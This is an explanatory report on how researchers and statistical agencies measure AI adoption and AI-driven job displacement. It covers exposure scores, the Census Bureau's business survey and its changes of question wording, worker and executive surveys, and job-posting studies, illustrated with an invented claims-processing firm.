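# Measuring AI Adoption and Job Displacement When Firms Withhold the Data

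## What counts as AI adoption and displacement, and why employers do not say

Researchers studying artificial intelligence and jobs want to know how many firms use AI, what they use it for, and how many jobs disappear as a result. Employers hold most of this information. US law requires them to report what they pay each worker and, if they are large, when they plan a mass layoff, but it generally does not require them to report whether they use AI or why a job stays unfilled. Economists and governments therefore rely on substitutes such as surveys, job advertisements and payroll files. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, mapped the federal sources for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research institute, and concluded that they cannot yet show conclusively whether or how AI is changing the US labor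 market.

An invented firm shows where the difficulty lies. Alder Claims processes insurance claims and employs sixty entry-level clerks. About eighteen of them leave every year, mostly for better jobs, and Alder has always hired eighteen more. In January it buys an AI system that reads incoming forms and drafts replies. It dismisses nobody, but it stops refilling the clerks' posts, and by December it has forty-two. The arithmetic of any payroll is

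employment at the end = employment at the start + hires − separations,

where a separation is any end of a job, whether the worker quits, retires or loses it. In an ordinary year Alder's sum is 60 + 18 − 18 = 60. In the year of the AI system it is 60 + 0 − 18 = 42. Separations are the same in both years. Anyone counting layoffs would find none, and the people who lost out are applicants whom Alder never hired and who have no idea that AI had anything to do with it.

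Alder adopted AI in January, when it began using the system. The AI adoption rate is the share of firms that say they use AI, and it depends a good deal on how the question is worded. An employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its workforce. If one firm with 910 workers uses AI and nine firms with ten workers each do not, the plain rate is 10% and the employment-weighted rate is 91%. Neither rate measures how much a firm uses AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US financial executives and found that adoption was widespread but thin, with the median small firm expecting to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026.

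Displacement is work lost because AI does it, through layoffs, shorter hours or jobs left unfilled. At Alder, all of it is jobs left unfilled. Amazon is a real and much larger case, though it involves warehouse robots rather than office software. *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) relayed a New York Times report that, according to internal documents, robots would let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 US workers it would otherwise need by 2027. Amazon's chief roboticist had said that robots would replace menial tasks and not long-serving employees, which is compatible with hiring fewer new workers. The same pattern may hold more widely. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, the economist Liya Palagashvili testified that data on young workers in the most exposed fields looked "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs" (*Lawmakers want better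 data on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026, republished by Senator Jim Banks's office). She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models came out, in which case something else started it.

### Building an exposure score

AI exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, whether or not any employer uses AI. Alder's clerks were exposed before Alder bought any AI, and clerks at a rival that still does everything by hand are just as exposed.

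The scores that most later work borrows come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation into written task descriptions, 19,265 of them in the version they used. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, applied the same basic test: would a language model cut the time the work takes by at least half, with no loss of quality? The answer put each task under one of three labels:

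- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a worker with nothing more than a chatbot could halve the time.
- E2, exposure with added software: a chatbot alone would not do it, but a tool that someone could build on top of the model would. (Tasks that need image tools had a label of their own, E3, which the researchers then merged into E2.)

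The labels become a score for the occupation in three alternative ways. The measure α counts only the share of E1 tasks. The measure β adds half the share of E2 tasks, and ζ adds all of it. Suppose a claims clerk has ten tasks of equal weight, three of them E1, four E2 and three E0. Then α is 0.3, β is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and ζ is 0.7. (In the real scores, tasks that O*NET marks as core to the occupation weigh twice as much as supplemental ones.)

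The share of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on which of the three measures is used. By the human raters' labels, 3% of US workers have more than half their tasks exposed if only existing language and code abilities count, and up to 49% do if software still to be built is included. The middle measure, β, gives about 19%, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rebuilt the index with seven newer models and traced most of the gap between their labels and the 2023 ones to E2 tasks. They call the weight given to unbuilt software "a choice that no data can settle". Their index counts fewer exposed workers than the original if E2 tasks get the 2023 weight of one half, but more if they get no weight. They also note that analysts of employment in 2026 still use the 2023 scores. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from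 Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that such scores quickly lose their validity as models improve, which makes their continued use hard to defend.

Exposure ratings don't measure use, because the raters judged sentences in a database without observing any firms. Most of the raters also knew language models better than they knew the occupations. Among tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match to usage data from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, only 7.6% showed any measured use. This understates actual use, since people also use other companies' products, but the gap between what workers could do with AI and what they do is still wide. Still, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which draws on a 2024 survey of European workers, found that exposure strongly predicts who uses generative AI at work, and that some people use it even in the least exposed fifth of jobs.

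A high exposure score also does not mean that jobs will be lost. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure without distinguishing AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them. The clerks' score would be the same if Alder had kept all sixty of them and taken on more claims.

### Attribution and the counterfactual

Attribution is the judgment that a particular job loss was caused by AI and not by something else. It rests on a counterfactual, here the employment a firm would have had without AI:

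displacement = employment without AI − actual employment.

Alder knows it has forty-two clerks, but it has to guess how many it would have needed without AI. If claims grew by a tenth during the year, it would have needed sixty-six, and displacement is twenty-four. If a large client left in March and took a fifth of the work, it would have needed forty-eight, and displacement is six. The personnel records look identical in both cases. AI can also complicate the estimate by bringing growth of its own, because cheaper processing may win customers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) describes research on early forms of AI in which employment shifted away from jobs where AI could substitute for more tasks, yet those jobs still grew on net because the firms grew.

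Some researchers ask executives to estimate AI's effect on headcount. From such answers, Baslandze and colleagues calculated that AI would lower US employment in 2026 by about 502,000 jobs, under 0.4% of the total, with a range of roughly 262,000 to 741,000. The estimate is somewhat less precise than it looks, because executives picked from bands such as "decreased somewhat (-1 to -5%)" and the researchers entered the midpoint of each band. Asked in their own words which roles AI would replace, half the firms answered none and 6% were unsure. The same executives reported larger productivity gains from AI than their revenue and headcount implied. The researchers attribute this mainly to revenue that has yet to arrive, but the gap could also arise if executives overrate the tools.

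In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia similar questions. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Over the next three, executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% on average, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

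An honest firm's correct answer can also mislead. Suppose one of Alder's rivals uses AI to undercut a third firm that uses none, and the third firm loses its contracts and lays off clerks. Asked how many jobs it cut because of its own use of AI, the third firm truthfully answers zero. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) gives a precedent from trade. Between 2004 and 2011 the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked employers why they had made mass layoffs, and they attributed an average of 11,000 job losses a year to moving work abroad. Later studies of trade flows linked imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 US manufacturing jobs a year. The two figures measure somewhat different things, because the second includes plants that moved no work abroad but lost customers to imports. An employer questionnaire cannot capture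 those losses, which were probably the larger part of the total.

### Why employers do not say

Some firms therefore have no figure to withhold. Alder's personnel system records why each clerk left but has no field for why nobody replaced them. The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, a memo against a bill that would make larger employers report yearly on AI and their workforce, calls it "operationally impossible" to separate AI from restructuring and market shifts. The Council was lobbying, and its claim is too strong, because 44% of the firms that Baslandze and colleagues surveyed could describe at least some work that AI was replacing or would replace. But describing the work is much easier than counting the jobs, and the Council has a point about the counting.

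Legal risk gives firms a reason not to start counting the jobs that AI displaces. A layoff that falls more heavily on older workers can bring a discrimination suit even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, and shifting explanations for the cuts help the plaintiffs. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *The AI Workforce Shift Is Here* (2026) advises employers to write down which processes they are automating and which units this affects, ideally under attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with its lawyers out of court. It also warns that several small cuts from one automation project can add up to a mass layoff that requires public notice. *The Rise of AI-Driven Layoffs*, from the law firm Frier Levitt, cautions that what an employer says about AI can suggest that its stated reason for a dismissal is a pretext. These are lawyers' recommendations, and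 nobody has shown how many clients follow them. A firm that does will have its best account of how AI affects its jobs in files that outsiders cannot see.

Reputation is the best documented motive for employers' silence. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (August 2026) reported that executives who once boasted of needing fewer people now word their announcements to keep AI and job cuts apart. Etsy's chief executive said that AI did not drive the company's 220 cuts, and a spokesperson told Axios that Etsy had chosen that framing carefully. Fox and Shorey (2025), in *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation*, point out that in the Amazon documents the company avoids the words "automation" and "AI" and prefers "cobot" to "robot". Employers may also stay quiet for fear of taxes. According to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026),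 an earlier version of the New York bill included a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI.

Commercial secrecy is a less well-supported reason for withholding the data. The Business Council argues that even aggregated public reports could expose a firm's workflows to competitors, but its memo gives no example of this happening. The objection also applies mainly to descriptions of how a firm uses AI. A rival would probably learn little from the number of posts Alder left empty.

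Other firms have an incentive to overstate AI's role in layoffs. Investors like to hear that AI spending is paying off, so a firm may blame AI for cuts that really follow from weak sales or earlier over-hiring, a practice called AI-washing. Axios, citing the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, reported that employers had attributed nearly 113,000 job cuts to AI by August 2026, about 24% of all those announced that year. Yet in a Gallup poll published in June and cited by the National Law Review, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason. The two numbers need not match, because announcements come mostly from large companies and Gallup asked workers, but a gap that wide is reason to be wary of both. What employers say also seems to depend on the audience. More than 160 companies filed layoff notices with New York in a little over a year after the state began asking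 about automation, and the National Law Review found that none had named it. Employers' statements can therefore overstate or understate AI's role, so no simple correction will remove the error.

### What employers must already report

Nearly every US employer must report to its state each quarter what it paid each worker, for unemployment insurance. The WARN Act also requires larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs and plant closures. Beech points out that these notices go to state and local governments, not the federal government, and that the Act leaves out smaller employers, remote workers and independent contractors. For data beyond these filings, federal agencies rely heavily on surveys, and response rates have been falling.

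Eighteen names would disappear from Alder's wage records, and none would replace them. Most states do not collect job titles in these records, so an analyst could not tell that the missing workers were clerks, and no state form in the series records why workers left. Alder would not have to give a layoff notice. Beech concludes that no single source can reliably identify when firms are reducing jobs through attrition, which is the only way Alder cut jobs.

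### What would count as early warning

Governments want to learn of such job losses early enough to respond with retraining money or longer unemployment benefits. Lead time is how much earlier a government learns of a job loss from another source than from ordinary statistics, so it depends on which statistic is used for comparison. The monthly federal payroll survey reports employment by industry in under a month, so almost no other source can reveal a fall in total jobs sooner. Estimates by occupation are much slower. The Congressional Research Service notes that each one pools three years of answers, so a change shows up only over three-year periods. A source that revealed within six months that firms had stopped hiring claims clerks would be months later than the payroll survey but years earlier than the occupational estimates.

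A fast signal is of little use if it is wrong. A false alarm is a report of AI displacement where there was none, as when a firm engages in AI-washing. A missed case is displacement that produces no signal. A system that tracks only layoffs would miss Alder, for example. Even a system that looks accurate can produce more false alarms than true reports. If 50 of 1,000 firms are displacing workers, a questionnaire that catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest will produce 40 true reports and 95 false ones, so about 70% of its flags are wrong. Requiring stronger proof before counting a firm as a case would reduce the false alarms but miss more firms like Alder.

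## The Census Bureau's business survey and the effect of question wording

The most frequent official measure of how many U.S. employers use AI comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to a different batch of businesses every two weeks. In the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0% of businesses with employees reported using AI, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the results that the health-data consultancy Kent Applied keeps up to date. The figure was 3.7% when Census first asked, in September 2023 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). About a third of the rise came in one step in November 2025, when Census changed the wording of the question.

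### How the survey works

Once a year Census draws about 1.2 million businesses from its register of employers, leaving out farms, railroads, religious organizations and government agencies, among others. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes how Census sorts the sample by industry, state, metropolitan area and payroll, then divides it into six panels of about 200,000 businesses with much the same mix. Census sends the questionnaire to a different panel every two weeks, so each business receives it every twelve weeks, four or five times in all. After a year Census replaces the whole sample and does not select the same businesses again for at least another year.

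The biweekly survey takes about nine minutes, and most of its questions concern ordinary matters such as sales, staffing and prices. Census publishes the answers within weeks, and this speed is the survey's main merit for early warning. The larger Annual Business Survey has included detailed AI questions in some years, but those answers are about two years old when they appear, as Goldschlag (2026), an economist who worked on the Census Bureau's early AI studies, points out in the review *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*.

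The survey is voluntary, and Goldschlag puts the response rate at 10 to 15%. Census counts a business as a nonrespondent even if its email bounced, so the rate among businesses that saw the questionnaire is probably a little higher. To account for the missing replies, Census groups the panel by state and size, then by industry and size, and scales up the replies in each group to match the number of businesses it wrote to. If 1,000 small businesses in a state were sent the questionnaire and 100 replied, each reply counts ten times, before a similar correction for industry.

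The correction works only if businesses that reply use AI at the same rate as those of the same size, state and industry that don't. Suppose Census surveys 1,000 similar businesses, 200 of which use AI, and 15% of the users reply but only 10% of the others. Census would receive 30 replies from users and 80 from non-users, giving an adoption rate of 27% when the true rate is 20%. Scaling up every reply by the same factor doesn't change the 27%. The published margins of error cover only random sampling error, and the Census Bureau acknowledges that the size of other errors is often unavailable.

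Nonresponse could bias the results in either direction. A manager pleased with a new AI tool may be more likely to respond, while a firm whose lawyers worry about what it puts in writing may ignore the survey. The survey has an advantage over public disclosure rules because an honest answer carries little risk to a firm's reputation. Federal law requires the Census Bureau to keep each business's reply confidential, as the bureau tells respondents in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*.

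The survey has the least data on large employers. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, Allen (2026) reports that each round in late 2025 received about 20,000 replies, 2.2% of them from firms with 250 or more workers. Those roughly 440 firms represent a group that employs 56% of American workers. State governments get even less data. Census counts businesses with sites in several states only in the national total, so the state tables leave out many of the biggest employers. Goldschlag also finds that Census withholds about 28% of the state-level figures to protect confidentiality.

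### Two changes of wording in eleven months

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. It chose the narrow wording to capture substantial use and exclude what its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) calls "simple tasks like drafting emails". On November 17, 2025, it began asking about AI use "in any of its business functions", keeping the same examples in parentheses (machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents, voice recognition). Alder Claims, which uses AI to process claims, would have answered yes to both versions. A rival that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements should have answered no to the first and yes to the second.

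The measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%. A government shutdown kept Census from collecting data between the two measurements, from October 6 to November 16. Some firms must have adopted AI in those weeks, but probably not many. By Allen's figures, the old series had grown by 3.9 percentage points over the preceding year, a pace that would add about half a point in six weeks. Nearly all of the jump is therefore an effect of the change in wording.

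Census researchers spent the first half of 2025 testing a longer set of AI questions in interviews. The Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025), a filing to the White House budget office, lists wider coverage of AI "across business functions beyond production" as the leading change. Census then made the same change to its regular question. The old and new answers measure different things, so the new ones form a separate series. Census could not have scaled up the old figures to match, because the effect of the wording varied so much by industry. Allen finds that the rate in professional services rose by 47%, to about 33% of firms, while in manufacturing it rose by 159%, from roughly 5% to 12%.

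The change in wording broke the continuity of the only frequent official record three years after ChatGPT's release. Goldschlag accepts that definitions may need updating as the technology changes. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) praises Census's willingness to experiment but lists changing questions among the obstacles to research. Census could have kept the old wording for half of each panel for a few months, which would have measured the effect of the wording in each industry but made the figures noisier during the test.

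The old question was arguably better for studying displacement. Under the new wording, an insurer that automates its claims desk and one that uses a chatbot to edit its newsletter both count as adopters, but only the first is likely to need fewer clerks. The new question better measures how far AI has spread, but a rise in reported adoption does not necessarily mean that more work is at risk.

The second change came on October 19, 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, noticed that the question now referred to "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. Census attributed the change to Executive Order 14434. The new version also gives more concrete examples, including customer-service agents, forecasting and pricing. Kent Applied's table shows 24.6% of businesses using AI in the last round under the old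 name, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The rate had been climbing by about half a percentage point per round, so the new name doesn't seem to have changed the answers much, although two rounds are too few to rule out an effect of about a point.

### The European list of eight technologies

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey of firms' technology use in 32 countries. Its questionnaire lists eight kinds of AI, including machine learning, speech recognition, image recognition and text generation, and asks firms whether they use any of them for any business purpose. European firms reported more AI use than American firms did in response to the older American question, although surveys of workers showed Americans using AI more than Europeans did.

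Economists at the St. Louis Fed suspected that the Census Bureau's survey understated AI adoption because its question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. Among European firms that use AI, only about 21% use it in production processes, compared with 35% for marketing and sales and 31% for organizing the business. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. In the first quarter of 2025, about 7% of US firms reported using AI to produce goods or services, compared with about 4% in the EU. Based on the relationship across European countries, the economists projected that 34% of US firms used AI for any purpose, about the same share as in the Netherlands.

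When Census broadened its question, however, the rate reached only 17%. The projection misses by even more if it starts from the 10% that Census measured just before the change, because the same method then predicts 45.4%. The economists considered whether the gap arises because the European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but leaving them out of the American data makes little difference. They give more weight to the list of technologies. A respondent faced with one general question may not think of the transcription feature in the office phone system, but would tick speech recognition on a list. Census has also run two longer sets of AI questions that name particular technologies or business functions, and both found higher rates than the regular question.

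Allen also raises the possibility that businesses used to the old question still think Census is asking about substantial use. A change of sample allows a rough test. The sample in place when the wording changed in November finished in July 2026, and Census replaced it with businesses that had not answered the old wording for at least a year, if ever. The rate barely changed, from 21.5% in the last round of the old sample to 21.8% in the first round of the new one, so habit is unlikely to explain much.

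The projection may also be too high. It assumes that American firms interpreted "producing goods or services" as narrowly as European firms interpret "production processes". A law firm or consultancy could reasonably have counted almost anything its staff did as producing a service, and the broader question produced the smallest proportional increase in professional services. If many service firms were already counting their office use of AI, the American rate had less room to rise than the European ratio implies. The economists conclude that the apparent gap between firms and workers was mostly due to measurement. Their evidence supports an effect of question wording, but the measured rate is still only half of what they predicted.

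### Counting firms and counting workers

A firm's answer counts once in the headline rate, whether it has three employees or thirty thousand. Take an invented economy of a hundred firms, ninety with 5 workers each and ten with 200. Suppose 17% of the small firms use AI and 37% of the large ones, which is the rate that the Census Bureau reported in spring 2026 for firms with at least 250 workers. (The fractions of a firm below disappear if everything is ten times bigger.)

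firms using AI = 0.17 × 90 + 0.37 × 10 = 15.3 + 3.7 = 19 of 100, or 19%

workers at those firms = 15.3 × 5 + 3.7 × 200 = 816.5 of 2,450, or 33%

If two more of the large firms adopt AI, the share of firms using it rises only from 19% to 21%, but the share of workers at AI-using firms rises from 33% to 50%. A change at firms employing 400 people would barely show in the headline rate.

In actual surveys, too, the AI adoption rate is higher when firms are weighted by employment. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues analyzed the AI supplement, a longer set of questions that Census attached to the survey from November 2025 to February 2026. They found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. The gap existed well before ChatGPT. In a 2018 survey analyzed by McElheran, Li and colleagues in *AI Adoption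 in America* (2023), fewer than 6% of firms used any of five AI-related technologies, while the employment-weighted rate was just over 18%.

The weighted rate is more useful to a government worried about jobs, but it depends heavily on the few hundred large firms that reply in any round. The supplement pooled all six panels, and its roughly 117,000 respondents probably included more than 2,500 large firms, so its 32% is much steadier than a weighted rate from a single round. The gap between large and small firms has persisted since. In Willison's averages for the six rounds to October 4, 2026, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more workers used AI, compared with 21 to 24% in every size group below 50 workers.

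### What firms reported about headcount

Census has run the supplement twice, first from December 2023 to February 2024. Both times it asked firms that use AI how AI had affected their total employment over the last six months. In the first round, 2.8% reported an increase, 2.6% a decrease and 94.6% no change. Tabarrok reports that two years later the figures were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%, and that weighting the answers by employment made almost no difference. He calls this unusually direct evidence from a very large sample.

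The question also suits a firm like Alder better than a count of layoffs would. Alder dismissed nobody, but it had fewer clerks in July than in January, so an honest respondent who connected the drop to AI would tick "decreased". But the answer doesn't record the size of the change. A firm that is down one clerk ticks the same box as a firm that is down a thousand, so readers can infer little about the net number of jobs from near-equal shares of increases and decreases. The question also misses firms that lose work to a competitor's AI. Even if almost every firm answered "no change", the estimate by Baslandze and colleagues that AI would cut US employment by under 0.4% in 2026 could still be right, because losses of that size could come from a small minority of firms.

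Bonney and colleagues found that headcount decreases were more common among firms that used AI in more business functions and had spent more on adapting their operations to it. Once they controlled for both factors, they found no significant link between the number of tasks for which employees used AI and falling headcount. These are correlations at one point in time, and a firm that was already reorganizing may have bought AI and cut staff for the same reason. Still, the results suggest that a yes-or-no adoption question leaves out most of what matters for jobs. Sixty-four percent of adopters told the Census Bureau that they had changed nothing about the business in order to use AI.

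Answers about tasks are harder to compare across the two rounds. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that about 27% of AI-using firms in the first round said AI had replaced some worker tasks. Tabarrok puts the share in the second round at 10%. Firms are unlikely to have handed that much work back to people. Census revised the task question between the rounds, and the two percentages may also cover different groups of firms. The choice of group makes a large difference even within the second round. Tabarrok reports that 44% of AI-using firms said AI supplemented employees' work, but Bonney and colleagues give 91%, presumably because they count only firms that reported some effect on tasks.

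Among businesses where AI had taken over tasks, the share reporting a large number of them rose from 2.4% to 7.1%. That may be an early sign of deeper substitution. But the newer figure represents roughly 150 businesses, since 18% of respondents used AI and a tenth of those used it to replace tasks.

Firms' forecasts have a mixed record. In the first supplement, about 12% of AI users expected AI to change their employment in the near future, but two years later only 4.3% reported that it had. Many of the later respondents were new to AI, which probably lowered the figure. Firms have become better at forecasting adoption. According to TechInformed's summary, a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper compared expected AI use with actual use six months later. In late 2025, a little over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. A government could reasonably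 use the survey to forecast adoption over the short term, but not yet to forecast job cuts. Ron Jarmin of the Census Bureau wrote in *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (2026) that it is difficult to attribute effects to AI from this survey or others.

### Asking workers and executives

Estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9% to 78% in Goldschlag's comparison. Much of the spread reflects who answers the question. Allen compares the Census survey with a survey of workers and a survey of executives, all from the end of 2025. The table also includes the employment-weighted figure from the supplement.

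| Survey | Who answers | Replies | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Someone at the business | About 20,000 a round | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% of firms; 32% weighted by employment |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individual workers | 5,000 to 6,000 a quarter | Generative AI for one's own job | 41% of workers |
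| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | 1,032 | Any of seven technologies, including robotics | 78% weighted by employment; 54% for language models alone |

Workers can report AI use that their employers may not know about, including how often they use it and whether they use unapproved chatbots. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which academic economists designed to resemble the government's monthly household survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. The share using it at all was 43% in early 2026, according to Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?*. Goldschlag cites much lower 2025 figures from other worker surveys, 21% from Pew and 19% from Gallup, so asking workers doesn't eliminate the measurement problem.

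The worker figure provides a check on the Census one. The supplement also asked whether employees used AI in their work, and firms that answered yes employed 41% of workers. If 41% of workers use AI, as the worker survey found, then the share who work at firms where somebody uses it should be higher, because many of their colleagues surely don't use it. Either the people who answer for firms miss a good deal of employees' AI use, or the worker survey overstates it. The two surveys cover slightly different populations, since Census leaves out government agencies, but that could hardly explain the discrepancy.

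Surveying workers can also get around differences between national questionnaires. Euronews (2026) describes a survey that asked more than 5,000 people in the United States and six European countries about AI at work. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, found "no clear evidence" that recent adoption was associated with systematic changes in employment in either the United States or Europe. Worker surveys are a poor way to measure displacement, however. Goldschlag considers household surveys badly suited to explaining why firms hire or lay off, and a question about AI in one's job misses people who no longer have one. The applicants Alder never hired could not tell an interviewer that AI was the reason.

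Executives can report on plans and technology across the whole firm, while the employee who opens the Census email may know little about either. In late 2025, about 10 or 11% of Census respondents said they did not know whether the business used AI. The Census Bureau includes them in the total, and excluding them would raise the 18% adoption rate only to about 20%. Respondents who said they did not know therefore explain little of the gap between 18% and 78%.

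Allen thinks the largest cause of the gap is the mix of firms. Only 38% of the executives' replies came from firms with fewer than fifty workers, which make up 95% of all US firms, and the published rate then weights firms by employment. The Census supplement, published after Allen wrote, makes this explanation look less convincing. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises them from 18% to 32%, which leaves 46 points of the 60-point gap unexplained. Much of the rest must come from the question, since the executives chose from a list that included robots and autonomous vehicles. Their figure for language models alone is 54%, closer to the 41% of workers at firms where Census respondents reported employee use. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel some pressure to report AI use because it signals efficiency.

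Still, only firms can say what they intend to do. Most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on jobs or productivity so far, but according to Goldschlag, only about four in ten expected none over the next three years. The executives also gave their answers as percentages of headcount, which the Census question doesn't collect. A bipartisan group of senators has urged the statistical agencies to start asking businesses how many hires and layoffs are directly related to AI.

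Spending records don't depend on how a survey question is worded. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in one spending dataset were paying for AI by September 2026, about twice the share that Census found. Goldschlag warns that the customers of a single payments company are not representative of American businesses.

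## Job postings as evidence of which firms use AI and whom they stop hiring

Researchers also look for signs of AI use in job advertisements, which are public as soon as they are posted. A firm that advertises for someone to build an AI system is probably adopting AI, and a firm that stops advertising for junior clerks may have less work for them. But employers write advertisements to attract applicants, not to describe how the firm works, so they give only indirect evidence about AI.

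### How adverts become data

Much of this research uses data from Lightcast, a company that collects online job adverts and licenses the data. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, describe the collection as nearly every vacancy posted online, drawn from thousands of job boards, recruitment sites and employers' own pages. The job board Indeed builds its counts from the adverts on its own site, so they can also change when employers move to or from Indeed.

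The same vacancy often appears in several places. If Alder Claims advertises for a clerk on its own website and on three job boards, a simple count gives four vacancies. The data company has to recognize the copies, for instance by comparing the employer, job title, location and wording, and keep only one. But if two Alder offices each need a clerk and use identical wording, the data company may merge two vacancies into one.

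Software then gives each advert an occupation code and extracts the location, skills and years of experience required. Adverts often leave out the experience, and Lambert and Schindler warn that a blank doesn't always mean none is needed. They correct for this by giving extra weight to adverts that state a requirement when similar ones usually don't. If half of all adverts for claims clerks state a requirement, each of those counts twice. The correction works only if the jobs in the other half require about the same experience.

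Researchers first inferred AI use from the skills listed in job adverts. In the 2010s, a firm that wanted AI often had to hire people to build it, so an advert asking for machine learning was a reasonable sign of use. The best-known early study, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo, 2022), used the tasks and skills in US adverts from 2010 to 2018 to identify workplaces exposed to AI. The adverts were collected by Burning Glass, now part of Lightcast. According to *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), the study found that exposed workplaces hired less, but the effects on whole occupations and industries were too small to detect. Hosseini and Lichtinger also cite a study that combined adverts with résumés and found that firms investing in AI in the 2010s grew faster in sales and employment.

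Generative AI weakens the link between using AI and hiring specialists. Alder bought a finished product from a software company, so it never needed to advertise for a machine learning engineer.

### Firms that advertise for AI integrators

Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore searched for adverts for "GenAI integrators", people whose job is to put generative AI into a firm's daily work. They searched 198.8 million US adverts posted since September 2021, collected by the data company Revelio Labs, and flagged the 603,152 (0.3%) that contained terms such as "ChatGPT", "large language model" or "prompt engineering". A language model then classified 131,845 of the flagged adverts as seeking integrators. This step should exclude an advert for an accountant who is comfortable with ChatGPT but keep one for an engineer to connect a language model to a claims system.

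A firm counts as an adopter if it has posted at least one integrator advert. By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,111 firms in the sample had done so. These adopters made up 3.7% of the firms but 16% of the employment. The researchers checked this measure against workers' descriptions of their own jobs on LinkedIn. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of descriptions mentioning generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopting firms and 0.7 points at the others, so the adverts seem to identify firms where AI use grew faster.

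Hosseini and Lichtinger count junior staff using Revelio's résumé records, which are based on LinkedIn profiles and cover about 66 million workers since 2015. Revelio assigns each job to one of seven seniority levels based on the job title and the worker's history and age, and Hosseini and Lichtinger treat the bottom two as junior. Résumé records show changes much later than job adverts do because people often update their profiles late, which makes résumés a poor source of early warning. Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded the data in May 2025 and again in April 2026 to pick up the late updates.

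Their basic method is a difference-in-differences comparison:

estimated effect = change in junior staff at adopters − change in junior staff at non-adopters.

The estimate subtracts the change in junior employment at non-adopters from the change at adopters, so a 5% fall at adopters and a 4% rise elsewhere would give −9%. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown. Junior employment followed much the same path in both groups from 2015 to the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to non-adopters. A second version also subtracts the change in senior staff at the same firm, which removes shocks that hit the whole firm. It too gives a fall of about 9%.

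They found the fall mainly in occupations with high exposure scores. They also used a language model to match 355,013 adverts from 1,000 firms to task descriptions in O*NET. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI could speed up tended to drop out of adopters' adverts for junior jobs, but not for senior jobs. The estimate for junior jobs is only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence that AI was taking over the tasks themselves.

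Most of the decline came from hiring, as at Alder. After the start of 2023, adopters hired about 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than the comparison predicts. Junior separations also fell, by about 1.1 a quarter. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as about 80% of the earlier average, which is misleading because that average, 5.06 junior hires a quarter, appears to cover all firms, and adopters are much larger than the rest. Adopters made about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so the drop is closer to 25% of their junior hiring. The smaller figure also fits the main result better, since a net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter adds up to about 17 over six quarters, or 8% of the roughly 226 juniors at an average adopter.

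### Comparing adopters with other firms

Chandar and Klein Teeselink's *AI and Labor Around the World* (2026) discusses why comparisons of this kind are hard to interpret. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarizes the problems: firms choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption poorly, firms may act before they adopt, and adopters affect the rest of the economy. All four problems affect Hosseini and Lichtinger's study.

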